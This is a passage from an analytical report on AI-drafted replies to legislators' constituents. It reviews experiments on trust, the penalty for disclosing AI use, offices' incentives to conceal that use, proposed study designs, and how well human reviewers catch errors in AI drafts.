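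The advantage of human involvement also has two possible explanations. Participants who didn't know how the replies were written could only have been responding to the text, which a person had presumably improved. For those who did know, part of the advantage might come from reassurance that a person was in charge. An office could easily give the nurse that reassurance by telling her that staff oversee its AI, even if they spend only four seconds on each letter.

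Such oversight also falls short of human review if the aide checks only the draft and never opens the nurse's email.

### Good drafts and bad ones

GPT-3 often wrote badly, so Kreps and Jakesch ran a second experiment comparing relevant, responsive AI drafts with irrelevant, lower-quality ones. In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication*, the same research group later summarized its earlier work as showing that language models may reduce constituents' trust in their representatives when they perform poorly, for instance by repeating themselves. An office that gains trust by replacing boilerplate with AI-written replies could therefore lose that trust by drafting them carelessly.

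In 2020 or 2021 this gave offices a reason to check their drafts, since a constituent who asked about buses would notice a paragraph about bridges. Models now make few such mistakes in short letters. The error to worry about now is a fluent, relevant reply that slightly misstates the member's position, for example by implying support for the whole transit bill when the member supports only the grant. The nurse would have no way of spotting this until the vote and would probably rate the letter highly, so the penalty for bad drafts, which depends on constituents noticing them, would not protect against this error.

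There appears to be no direct replication with a newer model. The nearest evidence on how far the writing has improved comes from television debate. *Voters find AI-generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study based on the BBC programme *Question Time*, in which politicians and other panellists answer questions from a live audience. People judged AI-generated answers more authentic and more relevant than the ones real politicians had given. The comparison favours the AI because the politicians were speaking live, whereas a representative's office has time to polish its letters. Still, it suggests that AI-written political text no longer strikes readers as artificial. An artificial tone was one of the few things that might have made the nurse suspicious.

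*Enhancing Public Health Policy Communication Through Government–Citizen Social Media Interactions* (Zhang and Lu, 2025) included an AI-powered bot among four kinds of agent replying to a citizen's inquiry on a government social media page. But the study looked at the effect on onlookers. A letter has no onlookers, so nobody but the recipient might point out that it missed the question.

### Rewording officials' replies in China

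A more recent experiment, *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens* (Zhang and Nie, 2026), separates the wording of a reply from the work behind it, although this wasn't its main purpose. It used 20 real exchanges from the Local Leaders Message Board, a Chinese website where people send complaints, questions and suggestions to local officials and receive written answers. GPT-4o reworded both sides. It made the officials' replies clearer, politer and more empathetic, and reassured citizens where appropriate by outlining the steps under way. It made the citizens' messages shorter and calmer, replacing aggressive or very emotional phrases.

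Each of 220 citizens then read six messages and rated the official's reply to each. Three of the replies were original and three were reworded. A separate group of 214 civil servants rated citizens' messages in the same way. All ratings ran from 1 to 5. The table gives the estimated effect of the rewording after adjusting for participants' backgrounds.

| Who rated what | Quality | Change with AI |
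|---|---|---|
| Citizens, on officials' replies | Politeness | +0.34 |
| | Satisfaction with the content | +0.28 |
| | Trust in government | +0.27 |
| | Emotional satisfaction | +0.27 |
| | Feeling of being heard | +0.24 |
| | Clarity | +0.10 |
| Civil servants, on citizens' messages | Politeness | +0.52 |
| | Respectfulness | +0.39 |
| | Clarity | +0.15 |
| | Ease of replying | +0.13 |
| | Urgency | −0.07 (could be chance) |
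| | Empathy needed in the reply | −0.11 (could be chance) |

Zhang and Nie also tested each type of message separately, but those results look implausibly strong, and the figures in the table are more believable. For service requests, they report a rise in clarity from 3.89 to 3.91 as highly statistically significant. The margin of error in their main analysis suggests that a difference that small, among about a fifth of the ratings, should be indistinguishable from zero.

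Trust rose by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, a modest improvement for something that costs almost nothing. Clarity improved least, though it is the quality of most practical use to someone trying to get a street light repaired.

The more important result is that people felt more heard, even though an official had already read each message, decided what to do and written an answer before the model reworded it. For the emergency messages, the average for feeling heard rose from 3.45 to 3.73, although the official was doing nothing more about the emergency. If AI can make people feel more heard without officials listening more, we can't tell from a survey of how heard constituents feel whether anyone is listening to them more.

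Zhang and Nie had expected civil servants to see the calmer messages as less urgent. The estimated effect was in that direction but too uncertain to confirm it, and they suggest that concern about AI flattening emotion may be overstated. That is a little generous to AI, because the results are also compatible with a loss of 0.17 points in urgency, or 0.23 in how much empathy the message seemed to need. For complaints, the needed empathy fell from 3.50 to 3.24. Röttger and colleagues likewise found that AI made British writers seem less angry. An aide who opens the angriest emails first might reach the nurse's later if a chatbot had softened its tone.

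Chinese local officials do a different job from a member of Congress. They often control the service a citizen asks about, and their superiors press them to answer promptly and satisfactorily, whereas a member of Congress answers to voters. A citizen who asks for a repair can see whether it happens, as with casework, but the nurse has no such check when she asks her member for a vote. The participants were also young, urban and highly educated (almost 90% had at least an undergraduate degree), and they rated replies to other people's problems.

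### Liking the letter, disliking the machine

People respond much less warmly when asked about AI in the abstract. In *Constituent Engagement Survey Results*, Moses, Neblo and Minozzi (2025) give the full figures from the survey of 1,001 US adults that Neblo presented to Congress. They asked a randomly chosen half of the sample, 508 people, about chatbots and three other ways of engaging with members.

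| Method | Likely to take part | Effective way for members to hear from people like them |
|---|---|---|
| In-person town hall with an independent moderator | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| Question-and-answer session on social media | 58.3% | 52.1% |
| Email newsletter | 63.9% | 41.8% |
| AI chatbot on the member's website | 31.0% | 20.8% |

More than half (55.5%) said they were unlikely to use the chatbot, and 41.8% of the whole group were *very* unlikely to. The margin of error for half the sample is a little over four points, so the 47-point gap in effectiveness ratings between town halls and chatbots is too large to be explained by sampling error. But about a third of respondents gave the chatbot a neutral rating, didn't know or said the matter wasn't important to them. Opinion may shift as more people come across these bots, and Moses and colleagues warn that such answers reflect present conditions.

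The wording of the question helps explain the result. Respondents were asked how well each method lets members *hear* from people, and a chatbot seems poorly suited to that because it answers on the member's behalf without the member knowing that anyone asked. It might work well for finding out the member's position on an issue such as late buses. Newsletters show the same split, as many more people are willing to read them than think they help members listen.

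The survey did not ask about AI-drafted letters, which people might mind less than a bot, but a larger experiment suggests they would still mind to some extent. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. They described a political campaign's plan to contact voters about an issue the voters cared about, and varied whether a human campaigner or an AI chatbot would talk to them. In both countries, people found the AI version less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it and were more inclined to avoid future campaigns. Only their willingness to take part in the conversation did not consistently fall.

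The penalty may be smaller for replies than for campaign messages, because campaigns contact voters who haven't asked to hear from them, while the nurse wrote first and wants an answer. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people expect a political conversation to involve someone who can be held socially accountable for what they say. That expectation seems at least as strong when the words supposedly come from their own representative.

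These findings are compatible with Kreps and Jakesch's. People can prefer a specific reply to a generic one and still object to how the office produced it, so their overall reaction will depend on whether they learn how it was written. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that most people will learn about AI persuasion from the news before they knowingly encounter it. If the local paper reports that a member's office uses AI to answer mail, constituents may discount all of its letters, including any that an aide wrote without AI.

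### Trust and deserved trust

Here, an office deserves a constituent's trust to the extent that it reads her email, takes her point into account and tells her the truth about the member's position. Her trust can increase because the office has become better at these things or because its letters have become better. The experiments with AI replies changed the letters. They asked people how they felt about the sender after one exchange, usually an imaginary one. In most of the experiments, there was no real office behind the letter, so there was no conduct that could have deserved trust.

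Soo and colleagues treat satisfaction with a reply and willingness to write again as indicators of democratic health. This was reasonable in 2019, when an MP's office could hardly send thousands of replies that engaged with everything people had written unless somebody read the messages. With AI, an office could now raise both indicators without anyone reading them.

People's sense of being heard can also change without any reply. Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues built an AI tool that finds and displays comments people have made at city council meetings, and tried it with 72 residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle (*Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, 2026). The share who agreed that local government heard their voice rose from 28% to 46% (about 20 people to 33), though the councils had done nothing differently. The sample is too small for the exact figures to mean much,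 but the residents weren't necessarily wrong to feel more heard. Some may have discovered that people who shared their concerns were already raising them in public, which is a reason to feel better represented. An AI reply that repeats a constituent's own concerns back to her gives her no comparable information.

A defender of AI replies could say that constituents often trust their representatives too little. An office may read every email and still answer with stock letters because nobody has time to write anything else. Its constituents then wrongly conclude that nobody is listening. AI would let this office send replies that reflect the attention it gives to their emails, and the resulting increase in trust would be deserved. Neblo told Congress that automated responses were not satisfying constituents, and for some offices the problem may be more with how they reply than with how well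 they listen.

I find no fault with that argument as far as conscientious offices go.

But a careless office can use the same software, and its trust ratings would rise just as much. To tell it from a careful one, researchers would have to know what the office did with the email as well as what the constituent thought of the reply.

### Varying the reading and the drafting separately

None of these experiments varied whether a person had read the constituent's letter. Soo and colleagues told participants how the MP had engaged with it. In Zhang and Nie's exchanges, an official had always written the original reply, and Kreps and Jakesch varied how involved a person was in drafting the reply. A better experiment would take real emails to a representative's office and randomly vary whether an aide reads each email and whether an aide or AI drafts the reply.

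This design has four groups. In the first, an aide reads the email and writes the reply. In the second, called human review, an aide reads the email, checks an AI draft against it and makes any changes. In the third, an aide writes the reply knowing only the email's code in the correspondence software, such as "transport, in favour", much as offices did when they sent stock letters. In the fourth, AI drafts a reply from the full email, and the office sends it without anyone reading the email or the draft.

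A few days later, the researchers would ask each constituent how much they trust the representative and how likely they think it is, from 0 to 100%, that a person in the office read their email. Unlike the trust rating, that estimate can be checked against whether a person did read it.

The invented numbers from the nurse's example show what might happen. She began with a 0.3 belief that someone would read her email, which rose to 0.77 after a specific reply and fell to 0.09 after a stock one. Aides sent specific replies to 80% of the emails they had read and 10% of those they hadn't, while AI sent them to 80% of both. The average beliefs in each group would then be:

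| Did anyone read the email? | Who drafted the reply? | Average belief, if constituents don't suspect AI | Average belief, if they know who drafted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Aide | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| No | Aide | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Yes | AI | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| No | AI | 0.64 | 0.30 |

When aides draft the replies, constituents whose emails were read are 48 percentage points more confident that they were read than constituents whose emails weren't. When AI drafts them, this difference disappears, whether or not constituents know about the AI. If an office reads 30% of its mail and switches to AI without telling anyone, its constituents' average confidence that their emails were read rises from 30% to 64%. In an ordinary trust experiment this would count as a success, but the office reads no more mail than before, so the whole increase is mistaken belief.

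Real constituents may not reason like this. Some might notice small signs of a human reader that the example leaves out, so a difference would remain even with AI. Others may pay so little attention to replies that the difference was never large even with aides, and AI could not reduce it much.

A group of offices could feasibly run the experiment. Researchers would need about 196 completed surveys in each of the four groups, or 784 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that AI shrinks the gap between read and unread emails by ten points on a 100-point scale. This assumes that answers vary about as much as the satisfaction ratings in Soo and colleagues' study, with a standard deviation of 25 points. If one constituent in ten responds, the experiment would need 7,840 emails. A House office gets only about 110 to 450 individually written messages a week, according to the Congressional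 Management Foundation's figures, so ten offices could collect enough in two to seven weeks.

Deliberately leaving emails unread sounds objectionable, although many offices already leave some unread because they lack time. The office could first remove casework and anything urgent, then have an aide read the remaining unread emails as soon as the survey closed. Staff would also have to approve the statement of the member's position in advance, so that no constituent received a false one.

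The researchers could also tell half the constituents, truthfully, who drafted the reply and whether anyone had read their email. This would need roughly twice as many emails, but it would help explain the disclosure penalty. People who learn that AI drafted a letter may object to the drafting itself, or they may assume that nobody read what they wrote. If the main reason is that they assume nobody read it, trust should largely recover when the office adds that an aide did. If trust doesn't recover, human review will raise it less than supporters of review hope, even if it improves the replies.

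## Experiments on disclosed and hidden AI authorship in other settings

Researchers have studied the disclosure penalty more closely in offices, classrooms and newsrooms than in constituent mail. Their experiments give a better idea of its size and causes. They also suggest what happens when people discover that a sender used AI without disclosing it, which none of the experiments on legislators' replies tested.

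### Admitting AI use and being caught

In 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona published 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, on how people react when someone discloses using AI. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that trust fell significantly in all 13. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

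*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and showed them a notice in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. One randomly chosen group saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the other saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second, a gap of 0.46 standard deviations. This measure is easier to compare across experiments than a percentage fall in a rating, which depends on where the scale starts. A gap of this size means that someone from the second group would trust the director more than someone from the first about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if disclosure made no difference. With so few participants, the true gap could be close to zero or nearly twice as large.

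Schilke and Reimann also tested gentler disclosures in the 2025 experiments, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed its output, and trust still fell. A gentle disclosure may do less damage than a blunt one, but an office that tells the nurse "a member of staff reviewed this AI-assisted letter" should expect to lose some trust even if the statement is true.

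Trust fell further when somebody else revealed the AI use, for instance after running the text through an AI detector. Schilke called this "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned", according to Ober. People presumably hold both the AI use and the silence about it against the sender. A former aide, a reporter, or chatbot instructions left at the bottom of a letter could expose AI use in a representative's office.

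### Why people mind

Schilke and Reimann's explanation is that disclosure makes people question the sender's legitimacy, meaning whether the conduct is proper for its setting. They divide legitimacy into typicality (whether people normally work this way), commitment (whether the sender puts effort and care into the job) and authenticity (whether the result is sincere and reflects the sender's own judgement).

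To see whether people think in these terms, they asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who says she has started using ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Seventy-six had concerns and explained them. Some said the practice wasn't yet common. Others complained that the manager was "not paying attention herself" to all the candidates, or that relying on AI in such a human process seemed insincere. The questions defined each kind of legitimacy before asking about it, so the answers can't show how often people would raise these concerns unprompted. They also didn't ask the other 54 why they didn't mind.

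In the warehouse experiment, disclosure lowered the director's ratings for typicality, commitment and authenticity as well as trust. Schilke and Reimann believe that people first notice something unusual, which makes them think harder about whether the sender cares and is sincere. The data fit that order, since typicality no longer had a detectable link to trust when the analysis included all three ratings. But they acknowledge that they can't establish that one impression caused the next, because they varied only the disclosure.

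A constituent might object to an AI reply because she thinks nobody read what she wrote, which concerns commitment, or because she thinks a machine shouldn't have drafted the answer, which concerns authenticity. The nurse's doubt about commitment may be reasonable. A manager who lets software screen out applicants is paying less attention to them, and an office that lets software answer the mail may be paying less attention to her. The office could address this doubt with good evidence that an aide read her email, but that evidence would do less to satisfy someone who thinks a letter in the member's name should come from a person.

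### The thank-you and the explanation

The penalty also depends on what a text is for. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, had 261 people in Japan read four short texts each and rate the supposed author. The texts covered six kinds of writing: persuading, interacting with others, reflecting, describing, exploring ideas and imagining. The researchers then told participants that AI had generated or edited some percentage of the text, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, highlighted those sentences and asked for new ratings. The analysis used 990 of these before-and-after evaluations. GPT-4o had in fact written all the texts, with light human correction.

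Ratings fell for every quality measured, and fell further when the stated share of AI was higher. The table combines the coefficients for three kinds of writing, apparently for a text with an average share of AI. Each quality's score is the sum of six items and can range from −18 to +18.

| Change in rating after disclosure | Describing | Persuading | Interacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | −4.7 | −4.6 | −6.7 |
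| Caring | −2.4 | −3.5 | −5.5 |
| Competent | −3.9 | −2.4 | −2.0 |

Writers of interpersonal texts, such as a thank-you letter or a note to a friend in hospital, lost about two more points of trust than writers of descriptive texts. Writers of persuasive texts lost no more trust than writers of descriptive ones. They lost more in how caring they seemed, but that difference could be chance. The persuasive category was varied, though, as it contained a political campaign speech, a comment on a news article and an apology letter. One participant objected to someone using AI "even just a little" for an apology.

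A reply to the nurse combines several kinds of writing. The paragraph explaining how the member will vote on the grant is description or persuasion. The opening, which thanks her for writing and sympathises about getting home after a late shift, is closer to the interpersonal texts, so she may resent AI most there. Keeping the paragraph on the vote fixed and letting a model vary only the acknowledgement makes the member's commitments consistent, but it uses AI for the part of the letter where people seem to want a human being.

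Many participants didn't mind the use of AI. In 38.6% of the written explanations, they gave neutral or positive reasons, most often that the AI had played an appropriate supporting role. About two-thirds of those comments were about texts with a stated AI share below half, so an office that drafts entire letters with AI can't assume constituents will be as tolerant.

In the study by Nakano and colleagues, participants formed an opinion of the author and then learned about the AI from somebody else, which is closer to exposure than to ordinary disclosure. Asking the same questions twice may also have encouraged them to change their answers. For both reasons, a notice at the top of a letter could have a smaller effect than the table suggests.

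### Text that people like until they learn who wrote it

Participants in the Japanese experiment were told that some of the texts were 0% AI-written. Several then thought better of the author, and one praised the writer of a report as "very intelligent, capable, and sincere", though GPT-4o had written that report too. People can evidently find sincerity in AI-written text as long as they believe a person wrote it.

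Yin, Jia and Wakslak's 2024 paper, which Nakano and colleagues cite, has the finding closest to constituent mail. Its title states the result: *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*. A good reply to a constituent is supposed to make them feel heard, and Zhang and Nie likewise found that Chinese citizens rated officials' replies higher on this after GPT-4o had reworded them. The label's effect isn't necessarily due to prejudice against machines, since being heard requires somebody to listen and a label gives people a reason to doubt that anybody did.

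Similar reversals occur with less personal texts. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on written answers (Parshakov and colleagues), advertisements (Zhang and Gosline), and students' trust in ChatGPT and experts (Walker and colleagues).

| What people judged | When AI authorship was hidden | When AI authorship was disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Messages meant to make people feel heard (Yin and colleagues) | AI could help people feel heard | The effect was weaker |
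| Written answers (Parshakov and colleagues) | People preferred AI's answers | The preference dropped |
| Advertisements (Zhang and Gosline) | AI's were rated higher | The advantage shrank |
| Correct answers for students (Walker and colleagues) | Students preferred AI's answers | Students favoured human answers |

Readers don't always prefer AI-written text when its authorship is hidden. In an experiment, Akpinar and colleagues showed 69 people, mostly with a background in machine learning, three versions of research paper abstracts: the original, an AI-edited version of the original, and one that AI generated from the full paper. Readers couldn't reliably tell which was which, though they were confident in their guesses. They rated the edited versions highest and the fully generated ones lowest. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and a current model would probably write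 a better abstract.

The result is encouraging for an aide who writes a letter and has AI tidy it up. It is less relevant to human review, where the AI writes the draft and the aide corrects it. Readers' beliefs about authorship also affected their ratings, whether or not those beliefs were correct.

### When some letters are human and some aren't

Constituents can believe that AI wrote a message even when nobody has told them so. A 2019 study of online profiles by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues found that people trusted a profile less if they thought AI had written it. Dibia (2026) explains in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* that this penalty, called the Replicant Effect, appears when people believe that AI wrote some of the texts and humans wrote the rest. Any individual text can then come under suspicion.

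Constituent mail is now a mixed environment. The earlier calculation showed that an office writing every reply by hand loses credit when other offices use AI, but it treated all specific replies alike. If the mixed-environment effect applies, letters that look machine-made will lose more credit than others. A formal, tidy letter from an aide could lose more of the nurse's trust than a casual one from a chatbot.

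Dibia looked for suspicions of AI authorship in 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books. Only 4.4% complained about it prominently. The share was 5.7% for gardening books and 35.1% for books about generative AI, though the latter was just 13 of 37 reviews. Some reviewers had specific evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as a general complaint about shallow or formulaic writing.

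Stock letters are so formulaic that a constituent who receives one may now think a chatbot wrote it, even if a legislative assistant did in 2015, and the office would struggle to prove otherwise. People are also poor judges of authorship. Dibia cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants correctly identified AI-written self-descriptions only 50% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. People who write with language models every day do much better, so the constituents most likely to spot an AI letter may be those who use AI to write their own.

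### What people take a label to mean

A label disclosing AI use can clarify authorship only if people understand it as the sender intended. In a 2024 experiment by Altay and Gilardi, readers considered headlines less accurate and were less willing to share them when they were labeled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reports that Altay and Gilardi attributed this reaction to readers assuming that AI had produced the content entirely, with no human supervision.

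If constituents make the same assumption, a short notice about AI will mislead some of them. The nurse could conclude that nobody had read her email, even though an aide had read it twice and rewritten half the draft. An office that reviews its AI drafts would then lose as much trust as one that doesn't, and would have less reason to keep paying for the aide's time.

One remedy is to give readers a more detailed disclosure, which Prajod and colleagues tested on news articles. They recruited 40 people from around a research institute and analysed data from 34. They excluded the other six for not noticing or reading the disclosure in at least one session, although it was at the top of each article and the researchers had told them to read it. Everyone first read four articles with no disclosure. One group then read articles with a single line about AI, and the other read articles with a paragraph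 describing what the AI had done, stating that human editors had reviewed the result, and giving an address for reporting errors.

| Disclosure | Trust in the news outlet (out of 15) | Would subscribe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 50% |
| One line | 10.3 | 44% |
| Detailed | 9.9 | 28% |

Detailed disclosure significantly lowered trust in individual articles only for lifestyle news, where the average score fell from 9.9 to 9.2. Trust in political articles hardly changed. The large fall in subscriptions was statistically significant only for articles that AI had mostly written, and that comparison included fewer than 20 people who saw the detailed disclosure. Boredom or tiredness may explain part of the difference, since the articles without disclosure always came first.

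The experiment is too small to show that a one-line notice doesn't reduce trust. But it gives no sign that describing human oversight restores trust, which agrees with Schilke and Reimann's findings on gentler wording. About two-thirds of the participants still preferred the detailed version because it was more transparent. People may want to know about AI use and still trust the sender less for disclosing it. An office that asked constituents which notice they preferred would therefore get a different answer from one that measured which notice reduced trust.

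### How voters judge politicians' use of AI

Lower trust doesn't necessarily mean fewer votes. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, asked 1,199 Americans in April 2024 about 15 ways in which campaigns use AI. These are five of them:

| Campaign use of AI | Worried by it | Saw it as breaking norms |
|---|---|---|
| Allocating resources | 50% | 48% |
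| Writing | 63% | 55% |
| Automating interactions | 68% | 64% |
| Deceptive robocalls | 69% | 64% |
| Faking grassroots support on social media | 76% | 70% |

The researchers classed writing and automated interaction as ordinary campaign operations and expected people to find them fairly unobjectionable. But automated interaction bothered respondents about as much as deceptive robocalls did, which suggests that constituents may also object to chatbots on members' websites. Writing drew less concern, although only about 30% of respondents thought it would get voters more involved.

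In a later experiment, 4,451 people read about deceptive AI use by a Democratic or a Republican candidate, or read nothing. Supporters of both parties disapproved when their own side did it, but they didn't rate their party any lower, and neither did independents or the other party's supporters. In a separate experiment, Jungherr and colleagues found that reading about deceptive campaign uses did change opinion about AI, raising support for halting its development from 29% to 38%.

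If parties escape blame for deepfakes, a member is unlikely to lose an election over an AI-drafted letter. But the experiment measured feelings about a party, which are unusually stable in the United States. A constituent might lose confidence in one member's letters and stop writing without changing her opinion of the party or her vote.

### Why an office would say nothing

Taken together, these experiments give offices a motive for using AI and keeping quiet about it. An earlier hypothetical example put a legislator's trust rating at 60 out of 100 after an AI reply with no disclosure and 52 after the same reply with disclosure. Suppose the rating falls to 40 if someone else exposes the AI use. If *q* is the chance of exposure, the expected rating for an office that stays silent is:

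60 × (1 − *q*) + 40 × *q* = 60 − 20*q*

This is higher than 52 whenever *q* is below 0.4. An office that wanted the highest expected trust on election day would therefore stay silent unless it thought the chance of exposure before then was more than 40%, or about 2.1% a month over a two-year House term. The numbers are invented, but whenever people trust a silent sender most and an exposed one least, a small enough chance of exposure will not deter such an office from staying silent.

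A single constituent is unlikely to expose an office, because people are bad at identifying AI text. A large office is still more likely to be exposed than a private letter-writer, because it sends thousands of replies, employs young staff who soon leave, and buys software with public money. In an article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann argue that fear of exposure can make people comply with a disclosure rule if someone enforces it strictly, for instance with AI detectors. Without enforcement, the rule mainly hurts those who obey it. In the example, the office that discloses its use of AI loses eight points of trust that the silent office keeps.

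People outside politics already behave much as this calculation predicts. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) cites a survey of more than 6,000 people in which 93.8% of news readers wanted journalists to disclose AI use, but notes that few writers do so voluntarily, partly because they fear for their credibility. A 2023 poll by the workplace app Fishbowl, cited by Schilke and Reimann, found that 70% of workers who used ChatGPT at work weren't telling their boss. One respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) says, "I don't tend to tell people I use AI for my emails." In *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, written for the Mexican business school EGADE, Schilke and Reimann observe that many people who value AI's help are cautious about admitting to it.

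Some people leave their AI use undisclosed without intending to deceive. In *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), a study of disclosure in academic work, participants weren't sure which uses they ought to mention, and one would disclose AI use only "if it was substantial". Several saw disclosure as an honour system, and one asked, "If someone doesn't state it and uses AI, how do you catch them?" A legislative correspondent who uses a chatbot to shorten a paragraph might sincerely think it not worth reporting. The member could then unknowingly give constituents a false assurance that people write all the office's letters.

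Offices that care only about votes have less reason to hide their use of AI. Jungherr and colleagues found no loss of favourability even for deception, so a member who is exposed may lose very few votes. But disclosure would probably lose very few votes too, so an office could be open about AI without much risk. Concealment makes most sense for an office that wants each constituent to feel personally attended to, and an AI-written reply from such an office is also the most misleading.

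### Applying this to a representative

Most of these experiments concern people whom others expect to do the work themselves. An employee might reasonably expect a managing director to take some personal care over dismissing someone, but few people who know how Congress works expect a House member to draft a letter about a bus grant. If the nurse already assumes that an aide wrote her reply, learning that the aide used AI should shock her less, and it needn't lower her opinion of the member's effort.

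A constituent may still see handing a reply to software differently from handing it to an aide, who is at least a person and could have read her email. She may also expect the office to be as open about AI as it wants her to be. Glessmer (2025), an academic discussing the 2025 paper on her blog, cites research in which students, who have to declare their own AI use, wanted their teachers to declare theirs. An office that discounts letters because they sound like AI could face a similar complaint if it hides its own AI use.

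A representative also signs the letter and has to answer for it. This could reduce the penalty, because a constituent who mainly wants to know where the member stands gets a signed position no matter who drafted the letter. It could also increase the penalty. One person interviewed about the human resources manager said moral legitimacy "requires clarity about accountability", and people expect more of that clarity from someone they elected than from a graphic designer. Nobody appears to have tested which effect is larger.

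Schilke and Reimann point out that they studied trust between people who barely know each other. Constituents often already have an opinion of their representative. A loyal supporter may not mind a notice about AI, while someone who already suspects that politicians don't listen may take it as confirmation. The average penalty in these experiments could therefore be about right for constituents overall but wrong for most individuals.

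### Whether the penalty is fading

Schilke and Reimann expect that disclosing AI use may reduce trust less as AI becomes routine. They argue that people begin to question a sender's commitment and sincerity because something strikes them as unusual, and may not do so once AI use is normal.

The evidence on familiarity with AI is mixed. Reimann told Ober that trust fell even among people who knew AI well and used it often. In the Japanese experiment, participants who rated their own AI skills highly reacted less negatively, but Nakano and colleagues found that self-rated skill mattered less than the kind of text. Neither result shows whether reactions will change over time. Heavy AI users today differ from other people in many ways, and someone who learns to use AI at work in 2027 won't necessarily come to think like them. No study appears to have repeated the same experiment over several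 years.

The disclosure penalty is the gap between two ratings, so it can shrink because people trust disclosed AI more or because they trust undisclosed letters less. A smaller penalty therefore may not mean that constituents have become more accepting. The earlier Bayesian example, in which the nurse starts with a 0.3 belief that someone read her email, illustrates the second possibility. If the representative's office discloses that AI wrote her specific reply, and AI writes such replies equally often for read and unread emails, her belief stays at 0.3. If the office says nothing, her belief depends on how many offices she thinks use AI in secret.

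| Share of offices that use AI in secret | Her belief after a reply that doesn't mention AI | Her belief after a reply that discloses AI | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.30 | 47 |
| A quarter | 0.55 | 0.30 | 25 |
| Half | 0.43 | 0.30 | 13 |
| All | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

The gap disappears because the nurse no longer takes any specific reply as a sign that someone read her email. Disclosed AI letters are no more convincing than they were at the start, but a researcher who tracked only the gap could mistake its disappearance for growing acceptance of AI.

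## Experiments on staff who draft with AI and on software that reads the mail

An office that admits to using AI will probably add that staff review every letter. Experiments can measure how much reviewers change the drafts and how many errors they catch. Software may also sort and summarise the mail before staff read it, and the representative then learns only what is in the summary.

### People playing legislative aides

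In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication*, Liye Fu and colleagues asked 120 Americans who listed politics as a hobby to play aides in a legislator's office. Each answered three letters on subjects such as health insurance and climate change. Forty people wrote unaided, 40 could request suggestions from GPT-3 one sentence at a time, and 40 could click a button for a full draft. Another 1,000 people rated how helpful and reasonable the replies were, on a scale from 0 to 1.

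| | No AI | Sentence suggestions | Full drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for three letters | 16.40 minutes | 15.77 minutes | 8.53 minutes |
| Share of the final words that came from AI | None | 51% | 76% |
| Average length of a reply | 116 words | 91 words | 88 words |
| Readers' rating | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Full AI drafts cut the time spent on replies by 48%. Part of the saving came from shorter replies, but the time per word still fell by about a third. Sentence suggestions saved no detectable time, perhaps because choosing between them took up whatever time they saved in writing.

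People who got full drafts mostly kept them, sending 31 of their 120 replies unchanged and discarding the draft only twice. They were less inclined to feel that they had written the emails than people who used sentence suggestions. They were keen to use such a tool for their own email but less comfortable with their legislators using it to answer them.

Readers gave a rating of 0.24 to generic auto-replies that real legislators had sent and 0.62 to unedited GPT-3 drafts, a difference of 0.38. Putting a person in charge of the draft added only another 0.07. An office that cares mainly about how much readers like its letters therefore gets most of the benefit without reviewing the drafts.

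When readers were told about the AI, the rating fell from 0.69 to 0.65 for replies that people had written from full drafts, a drop that could be chance. For unedited drafts, it fell from 0.62 to 0.56. The paper gives a p-value (how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large) of 0.07 for this second drop, but the test statistic printed beside it implies about 0.008, so the drop is probably real.

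None of the participants worked for a legislator, so they had no member whose position they could get wrong and no constituent who might complain. GPT-3 also wrote less well than current models. Real aides have more reason to be careful, but they have hundreds of letters to get through, and better drafts give them less reason to look closely. It's hard to say whether they would edit more or less than the participants did.

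Participants could have read the letter and the draft, found nothing wrong and sent the draft as it was, so the 31 unedited replies don't prove carelessness either. Participants spent almost three minutes on each letter, and the average letter and draft together came to about 170 words, which most people can read in under a minute. Researchers have to plant mistakes in the drafts to distinguish participants who checked them from those who never looked.

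### Doctors and faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2025 with doctors, who, like legislators' staff, get more messages than they can comfortably answer. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that twenty primary care physicians read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately. Medical Economics adds that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

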